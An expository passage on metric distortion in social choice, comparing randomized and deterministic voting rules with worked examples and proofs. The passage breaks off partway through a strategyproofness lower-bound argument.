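# Randomized voting with metric preferences: how much a lottery improves on deterministic rules when only rankings are known

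## What does a voting rule know, and how is its loss measured?

Metric distortion measures how far a voting rule can go wrong when it works from rankings alone. The candidates in an election may be people, policies or sites for a public building. Each voter has a cost for each candidate, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest total cost. The rule receives only each voter's ranking of the candidates, from lowest cost to highest. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the total cost of its choice to the total cost of the best candidate.

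A deterministic rule picks one winner, while a randomized rule outputs a lottery, a probability distribution over the candidates from which the winner is drawn. When costs behave like distances, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3, but some randomized rules can. The table of known bounds in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) lists 2.1248 as the best guarantee of a known randomized rule, and about 2.1126 as a limit that no randomized rule can beat.

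### Rankings and costs

A voter who ranks a above b may care a great deal or barely at all which of them wins, and the ballot looks the same either way. Rankings are ordinal, meaning they give order without size, while costs are cardinal, meaning they have sizes that can be meaningfully added.

Rankings carry less information than numerical costs, but they are easier for voters to provide. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), explains that people can compare two options far more easily than they can attach a number to each. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, by Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), adds that rankings keep the voting process simple and that a common format gives every voter equal power. Equal power would be a reason to use rankings even if all voters knew their costs exactly, since a voter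 could gain weight on a numerical ballot by writing larger numbers.

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term "distortion" in 2006, in a model that put no geometric structure on the voters' utilities. In that model, the loss has no upper limit. If two candidates split the vote evenly, one half of the electorate might be almost indifferent while the other half cares a million times more, and the ballots would not show which half is which. Later work often required each voter's utilities to sum to 1, which limits how much any voter can have at stake. Even then, the best guarantee worsens in proportion to the square of the number of candidates for deterministic rules, and in proportion to the square root of that number for randomized rules.

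Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, replaced the normalization with a geometric condition. They assumed that voters and candidates are points in some space, that a voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them, and that nobody running the election knows the space. Under these assumptions, the distortion of some familiar rules stays below a small constant, no matter how many voters and candidates there are.

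### The definitions

Write d(x, y) for the distance between two points. A pseudometric is an assignment of distances with these properties:

- no distance is negative, and every point is at distance 0 from itself
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

A metric in the strict sense also forbids distance 0 between different points. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) uses the strict version, while most papers on randomized rules allow a voter to be at distance 0 from a candidate. The choice doesn't affect distortion, because adding the same tiny amount to every distance between different points turns a pseudometric into a metric, preserves each voter's ranking, and changes the ratio of costs by an arbitrarily small amount. From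 here on, "metric" covers both.

A metric d is consistent with the rankings if d(v, a) ≤ d(v, b) whenever voter v ranks a above b. If two candidates are equally far from a voter, she may rank them either way. The social cost of a candidate is the sum of the voters' distances to that candidate, and the social cost of a lottery is its expected value: each candidate's cost times that candidate's probability, added up. (Some papers divide by the number of voters, which changes no ratio.)

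Now let f be a voting rule, σ a full set of rankings, and f(σ) the lottery the rule outputs. A deterministic rule is the special case in which one candidate has probability 1. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup_{\sigma}\ \sup_{d\ \text{consistent with}\ \sigma}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{c\sim f(\sigma)}\big[\text{cost}_d(c)\big]}{\min_{c}\ \text{cost}_d(c)}$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value that the ratio approaches if it never quite reaches one. Multiplying all distances by the same number changes nothing, so the unit of cost is irrelevant. If the best candidate has cost 0 the ratio is undefined, but Seddighin and Seddighin show, by the trick of adding a tiny amount everywhere, that the guarantee carries over: a rule with finite distortion must then produce a cost of 0 as well.

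*Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2016) sets out this formula for lotteries, taking the expectation under each metric before finding the worst metric. The rule first uses the rankings to fix its probabilities. An opponent who sees those probabilities then picks the consistent metric that makes the ratio largest, and the winner is drawn last. This order matters because an opponent who could wait for the draw would choose the worst metric for the actual winner. The lottery's score would then be an average of its candidates' separate distortions, and electing the candidate with the lowest distortion would do at least as well.

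### A small election with distances

Five voters live along a straight road and must choose one of three sites, a, b and c, for a library. Voters 1 and 2 rank the sites a, b, c. Voter 3 ranks them b, a, c. Voter 4 ranks them b, c, a. Voter 5 ranks them c, b, a.

Suppose the sites are at kilometres 0, 4 and 10 and the voters are at kilometres 1, 1, 3, 6 and 9, which produces the rankings above. The voters' total distance in kilometres is 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 20 to site a, 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 14 to site b, and 9 + 9 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 30 to site c. Site b is best, and a rule that chose a would make the total distance 20/14, or about 1.43, times as large as it would be with b.

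The rule has no access to the kilometres, though, and other positions fit the same ballots. The table compares electing b outright with a lottery that elects candidate a with probability 2/5 and b with probability 3/5, in three metrics consistent with the ballots.

| Sites a, b, c at km | Voters 1 to 5 at km | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c | Ratio if b wins | Ratio for the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
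| 0, 4, 10 | 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 | 18 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 1.80 |

In the second metric, the two voters who prefer a are located at a, and the other three are halfway between the sites. Site a is the best choice, and the total distance to b is 14/6 = 2.33 times as large. The lottery's expected total distance is 2/5 × 6 + 3/5 × 14 = 10.8, which is 1.8 times the total for a. The second and third rows rely on ties, but a slight shift in the distances would break every tie in favor of the site the voter ranked first and barely change the ratios.

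Three metrics can only give a lower bound on distortion. An upper bound must hold for every metric consistent with the rankings, so it requires a general proof.

### The half-distance inequality

Nearly every proof in this field rests on one observation, which goes back to the 2015 paper. If voter v prefers b to a, then v is at distance at least d(a, b)/2 from a. The proof takes one line:

$$d(a,b)\ \le\ d(a,v)+d(v,b)\ \le\ 2\,d(v,a)$$

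The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second holds because v prefers b to a, so d(v, b) ≤ d(v, a). Dividing by 2 gives the claim.

The triangle inequality turns a voter's preference between two candidates into a lower bound on distance. If candidates a and b are far apart, everyone who prefers b to a must be far from a, so a's total distance from the voters cannot be very small. Without the triangle inequality, rankings give no such bound, so the loss has no limit.

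Here is how Anshelevich and colleagues put it to use. Suppose the rule elects b, the best candidate is a, and s of the n voters prefer b to a. Those s voters together pay at least s·d(a, b)/2 under a. Having b instead of a costs them nothing extra, and it costs each of the other n − s voters at most d(a, b) extra, by the triangle inequality again. Dividing the extra cost by the cost of a gives

$$\frac{\text{cost}(b)}{\text{cost}(a)}\ \le\ 1+\frac{2(n-s)}{s}$$

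For the library, three of five voters prefer b to a, so the bound for b against a is 1 + 4/3 = 7/3, which the second row of the table reaches exactly. Four voters prefer b to c, so the bound against c is only 1.5. The worst case for electing b on these ballots is therefore 7/3. For the lottery, the table shows only that the worst case is at least 1.8.

### Where the metric comes from, and what it assumes

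The idea of placing voters and candidates in a common space is much older than distortion. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces the formal model to Duncan Black's 1948 work on committees and to Anthony Downs's 1957 argument that two competing parties converge on the centre, which built on remarks by Harold Hotelling from 1929. Black and Downs formalized the left–right spectrum, which began as a seating arrangement in the French National Assembly. Psychologists developed the same idea independently. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, credit Clyde Coombs with introducing it to psychology in 1950.

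Those models usually put everyone on a line or in a space of a few dimensions, which restricts the rankings they can produce. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, proved that when the number of dimensions is small compared with the numbers of voters and candidates, almost all possible sets of rankings can fail to fit. Real elections look partly spatial. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) maps a large public collection of them by similarity, and most fall somewhere between artificial elections generated in 2 to 10 dimensions and artificial elections from two models with no geometry.

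The distortion framework does not depend on how that turns out, because it allows every metric. Every set of rankings fits some metric. We can construct one by making each voter's distances to the m candidates rise from 1 towards 2 in the order of her ranking, and setting all other distances between different points to 1. Any two distances then add up to at least 2, and no distance exceeds 2, so the triangle inequality holds. The rankings also rarely rule out a candidate as the best one. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that every candidate is optimal in some consistent metric, unless all voters prefer one particular rival to that candidate.

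So ballots alone can never refute the general metric assumption. What it restricts is the costs. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives, for any voters v and w and candidates a and b,

$$d(v,a)\ \le\ d(v,b)+d(w,b)+d(w,a)$$

The metric assumption implies that if voters v and w both find b acceptable, and w also finds a acceptable, then a cannot be terrible for v. This can fail when, for example, two neighbours would both be content with road plan b, but plan a would suit one of them equally well and require demolishing the other's house. The framework also assumes that voters report their rankings truthfully and that it makes sense to add one person's cost to another's. The 2015 paper concedes that adding costs is not reasonable in every setting.

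Within those limits, the guarantee is strong. A rule with distortion 3 stays within a factor of 3 of the best candidate on a line, in a ten-dimensional policy space and on a road network, and nobody has to decide beforehand which description is right. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) defend the framework on roughly these grounds in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. They care less about whether a particular metric models reality, and more that doing well in such a demanding worst-case test is a sign that a rule does not behave unreasonably.

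### Majorities and cycles

The bound 1 + 2(n − s)/s depends only on how many voters prefer the winner to the best candidate, which suggests choosing a winner who does well in every two-way comparison. In a pairwise majority vote between two candidates, each voter supports whichever of the two she ranks higher. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in such a vote. In the library election, b beats a by 3 to 2 and c by 4 to 1, so b is the Condorcet winner. If another candidate is best, more than half of the voters still prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate, so the bound is below 3.

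Unfortunately there may be no Condorcet winner, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Three voters and three candidates are enough:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Here a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, so every candidate loses to another. Such a cycle cannot occur when an odd number of voters rank points on a line by distance, because the median voter's favorite candidate then beats all the others, but it can occur in a plane. Suppose the candidates are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 3, and voter 1 is on the side from a to b, one unit from a. She is at distance 1 from a, 2 from b and about 2.65 from c, which gives her ranking. Similarly, voter 2 is on the side from b to c, one unit from b, and voter 3 is on the side from c to a, one unit from c.

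In this metric all three candidates have the same social cost, about 5.65, so any choice is optimal. Under other metrics that fit the same rankings, the choice can matter. Whichever candidate the rule elects, two of the three voters prefer the same rival, and if that rival is the best candidate, then s = 1 and the bound guarantees only a factor of 5. For longer cycles, with m voters and m candidates arranged in the same rotating pattern, the bound for any winner rises to 2m − 1.

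## Why does a coin flip beat every deterministic rule?

When two candidates are exactly tied, a coin flip has a better worst case than any deterministic rule. Suppose half of the voters rank a above b and the other half rank b above a. Any rule that picks a single winner may choose the candidate whose total distance from the voters is three times the minimum, while the expected total distance under a fair coin is never more than twice the minimum. Anshelevich and colleagues used this example in 2015 to prove that no deterministic rule has distortion below 3, and Anshelevich and Postl used it to prove that no randomized rule has distortion below 2.

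### The tied election

Suppose candidate a is at point 0 on a line and candidate b is at point 2. *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2021) describes each half of the electorate as either impartial, standing midway between the candidates, or strongly in favor of its first choice, standing at that candidate's location. In the two metrics that matter, one half is impartial and the other strongly favors its first choice.

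| Who has a strong preference | Supporters of a at | Supporters of b at | Average cost of a | Average cost of b | Ratio if a wins | Ratio if b wins | Ratio for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Supporters of b | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The impartial voters are equally far from both candidates. As in the library example, a slight shift breaks the tie in favor of the candidate they ranked first.

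A deterministic rule receives the same ballots in both cases, so it elects the same candidate in both, and in one of them that candidate's total distance from the voters is three times the other's. If the rule breaks the tie by age or alphabet, the opponent knows who will win and can choose the metric that makes that candidate the worse one. Adding more candidates doesn't help either, since the opponent can place them so far away that every voter ranks them last and electing one would be even worse.

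Now let a lottery elect a with probability p. If the supporters of a have the strong preference, the lottery's ratio is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. If the supporters of b do, it is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Raising p lowers the first ratio and raises the second by the same amount, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/2, where both are 2. The fair coin also stays within 2 in every other metric that fits the ballots. Whichever candidate is best, half of the voters prefer the other one, so the bound 1 + 2(n − s)/s from the half-distance inequality limits the other's ratio to 3, and the coin's expected ratio is at most (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

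### Why hedging works

The opponent has to fix the metric before the coin lands. In one possible metric, a's total distance from the voters is three times b's, and in another, b's is three times a's, but no metric has both properties. A deterministic rule picks the worse candidate in one of these metrics, where its total distance is three times the better candidate's. The coin picks the worse candidate only half the time in either metric, so its expected total distance is twice the better candidate's.

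The same reasoning applies to any lottery. Write r(c, d) for the cost of candidate c in metric d divided by the lowest cost of any candidate in d, and p(c) for the probability of electing c. Then

$$\sup_d \sum_c p(c)\, r(c,d)\ \le\ \sum_c p(c)\, \sup_d r(c,d)$$

The left side is the lottery's worst case, and the right side is the average of its candidates' worst cases, each taken separately. In the tied election, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3. This gap is the entire benefit of the draw, and it disappears when a single metric is the worst one for every candidate in the lottery. For example, if every voter ranks b and a near-copy of b next to each other, the opponent can put the two at the same point, so splitting b's probability between them gains nothing.

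A lottery is especially effective with two candidates because one of them is always the best, so giving both a chance of winning gives the best one a chance. The worst case can be worse with more candidates, and Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that no randomized rule can guarantee a factor of 2 with three or more candidates.

### When one candidate has more support

Ties are rare, so suppose a fraction x of the voters prefers b and the rest prefer a. If a is the best candidate, electing b costs up to 1 + 2(1 − x)/x times as much. If b is best, electing a costs up to 1 + 2x/(1 − x) times as much. The opponent can reach both limits by making the winner's supporters impartial and putting everyone else at the other candidate. A lottery that elects b with probability p therefore has a worst case of

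$$\max\left\{\,1+p\cdot\frac{2(1-x)}{x},\ \ 1+(1-p)\cdot\frac{2x}{1-x}\right\}$$

One term rises with p and the other falls, so the best p again makes them equal. Setting p(1 − x)/x = (1 − p)x/(1 − x) gives

$$p=\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2},\qquad \text{distortion}=1+\frac{2x(1-x)}{x^2+(1-x)^2}=\frac{1}{x^2+(1-x)^2}$$

The best lottery, which Anshelevich and Postl call "proportional to squares", elects each candidate with probability proportional to the square of their number of first-choice votes. Its distortion is at most 2, since x² + (1 − x)² is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

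The table compares it with majority rule, random dictatorship (which here elects b with probability x), and a fair coin that ignores the vote count.

| Rule | 50/50 split | 60/40 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 3 | 2.33 | 1.22 |
| Random dictatorship | 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Proportional to squares | 2 | 1.92 | 1.22 |
| Fair coin | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |

Randomization helps most near a tie. With a 90/10 split, it lowers distortion only from 1.222 under majority rule to 1.220 under the squares rule.

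The 90/10 column also shows that a badly chosen lottery can do worse than a deterministic rule. If the candidate with 90 percent support is best, the other candidate's total distance from the voters can be 19 times as large. Random dictatorship elects that other candidate one time in ten, so its expected total distance can be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8 times the best candidate's. The squares rule elects the other candidate only one time in 82. Random dictatorship does better than majority rule only if the minority has more than about 38 percent of the votes.

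### Beating the best candidate head to head

With more than two candidates, a deterministic rule can safely elect a Condorcet winner b whenever one exists. If another candidate a is best, at least half of the voters prefer b to a, so the half-distance bound is at most 3. Pairing the voters gives the same bound in a form that extends to elections without a Condorcet winner. Suppose each voter who prefers a is matched with a different voter who prefers b, and let D be the distance between a and b. Electing b instead of a adds at most D to the first voter's distance from the winner and nothing to the second's, and the second voter is at least D/2 from a. The extra distance for each pair is therefore at most twice the pair's total distance from a.

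When majorities form a cycle, some candidate beats the winner, and that candidate may be the best one. Familiar rules can then do badly. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-choice votes. With n voters and m candidates, that winner may have only n/m first-choice votes, and the half-distance bound becomes 1 + 2(n − n/m)/(n/m) = 2m − 1. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that plurality can be that bad, and that the same figure holds for the Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking.

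### Winning through a third candidate

Copeland's rule, which Cai and colleagues trace to the 13th-century philosopher Ramon Llull, elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise majority votes. If there are no pairwise ties, then for every other candidate a, the winner b either beats a or beats some third candidate c who beats a. Otherwise, a would beat b and everyone b beats, and so would have more wins than b. The candidates with this property form the uncovered set, and Anshelevich and colleagues proved that electing any of them gives distortion at most 5.

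To see why, suppose that b beats c, c beats a, and a is the best candidate. Again write D for the distance between a and b, and e for the distance between a and c. A voter who prefers c to a is at least e/2 from a. A voter v who prefers b to c satisfies

$$D-d(v,a)\ \le\ d(v,b)\ \le\ d(v,c)\ \le\ d(v,a)+e$$

so v is at least (D − e)/2 from a. A voter with both preferences ranks b above a and is at least D/2 from a, which is the sum of those two bounds. If e is at most D, we can therefore add the bounds up over all voters. Each preference is held by at least half of the electorate, so the cost of a is at least n/2 × e/2 + n/2 × (D − e)/2 = nD/4. If e is larger than D, the voters who prefer c to a already contribute that much by themselves. Electing b adds at most D per voter, or nD in all, which is at most four times the cost of a.

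The estimate is wasteful in two places. It treats every majority as a bare half, and it charges every voter the full extra D. Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, improved on both. They fixed a threshold λ of at least 1/2 and required that, for every rival a, the winner b meets one of these conditions:

- at least a fraction 1 − λ of the voters prefers b to a
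- for some third candidate c, at least a fraction 1 − λ prefers b to c and at least a fraction λ prefers c to a.

The candidates who qualify form the weighted uncovered set, which is provably never empty. The conditions allow b to lose a direct vote by a moderate margin but require a larger majority on the link from c to a.

The direct condition gives a bound of 1 + 2λ/(1 − λ). For the indirect one, a voter who prefers b to c pays at most e extra, by the last two steps of the chain above, so only the remaining voters, at most a fraction λ, can pay up to D extra. When e is at most D, the ratio of the extra cost to the cost of a is then at most

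$$\frac{e+\lambda(D-e)}{\tfrac12\big[\lambda e+(1-\lambda)(D-e)\big]}\ \le\ 2\max\left\{\frac1\lambda,\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right\}$$

When e exceeds D, the ratio is at most 2/λ. Raising λ lowers 1/λ but increases λ/(1 − λ). The two are equal when λ² = 1 − λ, at λ ≈ 0.618, which gives a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.236.

The rule needs only the percentage of voters on each side of every pairwise comparison. For deterministic rules that use only this information, Lin and Wang (2026) achieve a distortion of 3.8284 in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, improving on an earlier record of 2 + √5. They also prove that no such rule can get below 3.1828, so a deterministic rule needs more information from the rankings to reach 3.

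### Matching voters to voters

Munagala and Wang also proposed a condition based on pairing voters, and showed that any candidate who meets it has distortion at most 3. They checked by computer that such a candidate exists in elections with up to 14 voters and candidates combined, but could not prove it in general. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that a candidate meeting a stronger condition always exists.

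Their condition on b is that we can assign every voter v a partner M(v), with no voter serving as partner twice, such that v likes b at least as much as the partner's first choice. (A voter may be her own partner.) Write top(w) for the first choice of voter w. For any other candidate a,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{cost}(b)&\le\sum_v d\big(v,\text{top}(M(v))\big)\\&\le\sum_v d(v,a)+\sum_v d\big(a,\text{top}(M(v))\big)\\&=\text{cost}(a)+\sum_w d\big(a,\text{top}(w)\big)\ \le\ 3\,\text{cost}(a)\end{aligned}$$

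The first line uses the condition on the partners, and the second uses the triangle inequality. The equality holds because every voter is a partner exactly once. For the last step, w is no farther from her first choice, top(w), than from a, so the distance from a to top(w) is at most twice the distance from w to a.

This is a more flexible version of the pairing argument for a head-to-head winner. The winner need not beat the best candidate, as long as the voters' other preferences compensate.

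The hard part is showing that a suitable candidate exists. By Hall's theorem on matchings, the condition is equivalent to requiring that, for any group of k voters, the candidates whom b matches or beats on at least one of their ballots together have at least k first-choice votes. Gkatzelis and colleagues assumed an election in which every candidate fails this test for some group, took one with the fewest voters, and derived a contradiction from a smaller election inside it. Their rule, Plurality Matching, elects a candidate who has such a matching. Its distortion of 3 equals the lower bound from the tied election, so no cycle, however long, can push the best deterministic guarantee above 3.

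### Plurality Veto

Two years later, Kizilkaya and Kempe found a rule that builds the matching as it runs. *Plurality Veto* (2022) gives the procedure:

1. Each candidate starts with one point for every first-choice vote, so there are n points in all.
2. The voters take turns, in any order. On her turn, a voter removes one point from the candidate she likes least among those who still have points.
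3. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

The ballots in the earlier library election were abc (voters 1 and 2), bac (voter 3), bca (voter 4) and cba (voter 5). Suppose the voters act in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. Each time a voter removes a point from a candidate, we can assign her a partner who gave that candidate a point at the start.

| Voter acting | Removes a point from | Partner | Points left for a, b, c |
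|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | c | 5 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 1 | b | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | b | 4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 5 | a | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | a | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The winning site, a, has points until the end, so every voter who removed a point from another site could have removed one from a instead. She must therefore like a at least as much as the site she chose, which is her partner's first choice. Since there are n points and n voters, each voter is a partner exactly once. This completes the matching, which Gkatzelis and colleagues needed a long induction to find.

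In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, b would win, so the order can decide the election, but the guarantee of 3 holds either way. Site a can win even though it loses to b by 3 votes to 2. From that vote alone, the half-distance inequality guarantees only a factor of 1 + 2 × 3/2 = 4 for a against b. The matching improves this to 3, partly because it also uses voter 3's ranking of a above c. The bound of 3 is reached in the third metric of the library table, where a costs 18 and b costs 6.

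Adding a random draw to this procedure doesn't necessarily help. Charikar and colleagues discuss a version, also due to Kizilkaya and Kempe, that stops after k turns and draws the winner with probability proportional to the remaining points. With k = 0, it is random dictatorship. Its general guarantee is a distortion of 3 for every k, no better than the deterministic rule's.

### The comparison without a metric

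A lottery helps much more when costs need not behave like distances. Here distortion compares the highest total utility of any candidate with the expected total utility of the winner. When each voter's utilities sum to 1, the best distortion is of order m² for deterministic rules and √m for randomized ones. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, credits Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) with proving that no lottery can do better than order √m, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) with a rule that achieves it.

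Simple arguments explain part of the gap. A plurality winner has at least n/m supporters, each of whom gives her favorite a utility of at least 1/m. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's can exceed n, so plurality is within a factor of m² of the best candidate. Drawing a candidate uniformly at random, without looking at the ballots, gives an expected utility of exactly n/m, which is within a factor of m. When there are many candidates, this draw has a better guarantee than any deterministic rule. With distances instead of utilities, it would have no guarantee, because a single candidate far from every voter can make the expected total distance arbitrarily large.

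Because of the triangle inequality, deterministic rules already do so well that a lottery can improve on them by only a constant factor, lowering the distortion from 3 to slightly above 2 at best. A rule that is good in one model can be poor in the other. For example, Plurality Veto may elect a compromise candidate with one first-choice vote. If utilities are unrestricted apart from their sum, all the other voters might value that candidate at zero. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah fixed this problem in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) by discarding candidates with few first-choice votes before running Plurality Veto. For any fixed ε > 0, a version of their rule has metric distortion at most 9 + ε, and its loss without a metric is at most of order m².

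## How well does choosing a random voter's favourite do?

Random dictatorship draws one voter uniformly at random and elects that voter's first choice, so a candidate with 30 percent of the first-choice votes wins with probability 0.3. Anshelevich and Postl proved in 2016 that its distortion is at most 3 − 2/n with n voters. At that time, the best proven guarantee for a deterministic rule was 5.

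### The proof

Let a be the best candidate, and let n(c) be the number of the n voters who rank candidate c first. Random dictatorship elects c with probability n(c)/n.

The first step limits how much worse c can be than a. As before, electing c instead of a costs the n(c) voters who rank c first nothing extra, and it costs every other voter at most d(a, c) extra:

$$\text{cost}(c)\ \le\ \text{cost}(a)+\big(n-n(c)\big)\,d(a,c)$$

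The second step shows that a cannot be too cheap. By the half-distance inequality, each voter who ranks c first is at least d(a, c)/2 from a. Every voter has exactly one first choice, so adding up over all voters gives

$$\text{cost}(a)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\sum_c n(c)\,d(a,c)$$

The third step averages the first inequality, using the rule's own probabilities:

$$\sum_c \frac{n(c)}{n}\,\text{cost}(c)\ \le\ \text{cost}(a)+\sum_c n(c)\Big(1-\frac{n(c)}{n}\Big)d(a,c)\ \le\ \text{cost}(a)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sum_c n(c)\,d(a,c)$$

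The last step holds because any candidate who can win has at least one first-choice vote. The sum on the right also appears in the lower bound on cost(a), so it is at most 2·cost(a). The expected cost is therefore at most (1 + 2(1 − 1/n))·cost(a) = (3 − 2/n)·cost(a).

The sums match because n(c) both sets c's chance of winning and counts the voters who must be far from a if c is far from a. A candidate far from a can win often only if many voters rank it first, and in that case a's total distance to the voters is also large.

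In the library election, sites a, b and c get 2, 2 and 1 first-choice votes, so the rule elects them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the three metrics of the earlier table, its expected total distance is 1.4, 1.8 and 2.33 times the minimum. The theorem guarantees a ratio of at most 3 − 2/5 = 2.6.

Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, found the bound of 3 independently, with a shorter calculation. If the draw picks voter v, then the distance from any voter w to the winner satisfies

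$$d(w,\text{top}(v))\ \le\ d(w,a)+d(a,v)+d(v,\text{top}(v))\ \le\ d(w,a)+2\,d(v,a)$$

Summing over w and averaging over v gives 3·cost(a). When w and v are the same voter, the inequality gives a bound of 3·d(v, a) on her distance from her own first choice, but that distance is at most d(v, a). Correcting this for every voter lowers the total to (3 − 2/n)·cost(a).

### The worst case

Anshelevich and Postl also showed that the bound is tight. Suppose candidates a and b are 2 units apart, n − 1 voters are at a, and the remaining voter is halfway between the candidates and ranks b first. The total distance to a is 1, and the total distance to b is 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1. Random dictatorship elects b with probability 1/n, so its expected total distance is

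$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 1+\frac1n\,(2n-1)\ =\ 3-\frac2n$$

With 100 voters, the total distance is 1 to a and 199 to b. The one voter who barely prefers b has a one percent chance of imposing an outcome with 199 times the total distance, so the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98.

The advantage over 3 vanishes as the electorate grows. The guarantee is 2.998 for a thousand voters and 2.999998 for a million. Over elections of all sizes, random dictatorship has a distortion of exactly 3, the same as Plurality Veto, so it does not establish a constant gap between randomized and deterministic rules. Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, credits Charikar and colleagues with the first rule whose distortion is bounded by a constant below 3, eight years after the random dictatorship result.

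The bad case requires a candidate with very few first-choice votes. If every candidate with any first-choice votes has at least s of them, the third step of the proof gives a bound of 3 − 2s/n instead. For example, if the least popular of these candidates has 10 percent of the first-choice votes, the distortion is at most 2.8 however many people vote. The bound also improves when voters like their first choice much more than their second.

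### Why the result is notable

Random dictatorship uses only first choices, and an organizer who draws the voter before the election has to ask only that one person. Deterministic rules do badly with first choices alone. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that with m candidates no such rule can have distortion below 2m − 1, which plurality achieves.

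An ordinary dictatorship always elects the first choice of one fixed voter. If that voter is the one halfway between a and b in the example above, the total distance is 2n − 1 times the minimum. Random dictatorship is a uniform lottery over n such dictatorships, each with distortion 2n − 1, yet its distortion is below 3. In any single metric, at most one voter's first choice can have a total distance 2n − 1 times the minimum. If two did, the average ratio over all voters' first choices would exceed 3 − 2/n.

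### Strategyproofness

A voting rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no voter can lower her expected distance from the winner by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Distortion guarantees depend on honest ballots because they cover only the metrics that fit the submitted rankings. If voters misreport, the rule may do badly in the real metric.

Under random dictatorship, suppose voter v names candidate x as her first choice. Her expected cost is

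$$\frac1n\,d(v,x)+\frac1n\sum_{w\ne v}d\big(v,\text{top}(w)\big)$$

Her ballot has no effect on the sum, and the first term is smallest when x is her true favorite, so an honest ballot is best for her. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) traces this property to Gibbard's 1977 work. Feldman and colleagues point out that the rule is also universally truthful, meaning it is a lottery over deterministic truthful rules, so a voter never regrets an honest ballot even after she learns the result of the draw.

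Plurality Veto lacks this property. In the library election, site a wins when the voters act in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. But voter 3, whose true ranking is b, a, c, can make b win by reporting b, c, a. She then removes a point from a, voter 1 removes c's only point, voter 2 removes one from b, and voter 5 removes a's last point, leaving b as the only site with a point.

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when there are at least three candidates and voters may submit any ranking, every deterministic strategyproof rule that can elect each candidate is a dictatorship. A rule that can never elect some candidate has unlimited distortion, since all the voters might be at that candidate's location. The best deterministic strategyproof rule for n voters therefore has distortion 2n − 1. Random dictatorship stays below 3, so among strategyproof rules the benefit of randomization grows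 without limit as the number of voters increases.

Choosing a random voter's favourite removes the incentive for individuals to vote dishonestly, but groups can still gain by doing so together. Feldman and colleagues give an example with candidates at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and voters at −0.51 and 0.51. If both vote honestly, the winner is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each voter's expected distance from the winner is (0.49 + 1.51)/2 = 1. If both vote for the candidate at 0, that candidate is certain to win and the distance falls to 0.51 for each voter.

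Strategyproofness also limits how low the distortion can go, even for lotteries based on full rankings. Feldman and colleagues proved that every strategyproof randomized rule has distortion at least 7/3, using the cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab:

1. Put the candidates at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. Some candidate wins with probability at least 1/3. The cycle treats all three alike, so call that candidate c.
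2. A voter who is equally far from a and b may honestly rank either one higher. Both ballots must give her the same expected cost, because otherwise a voter slightly to one side of her would gain by lying. If c is at a different distance from her, it follows that swapping a and b on her ballot cannot change c's probability.
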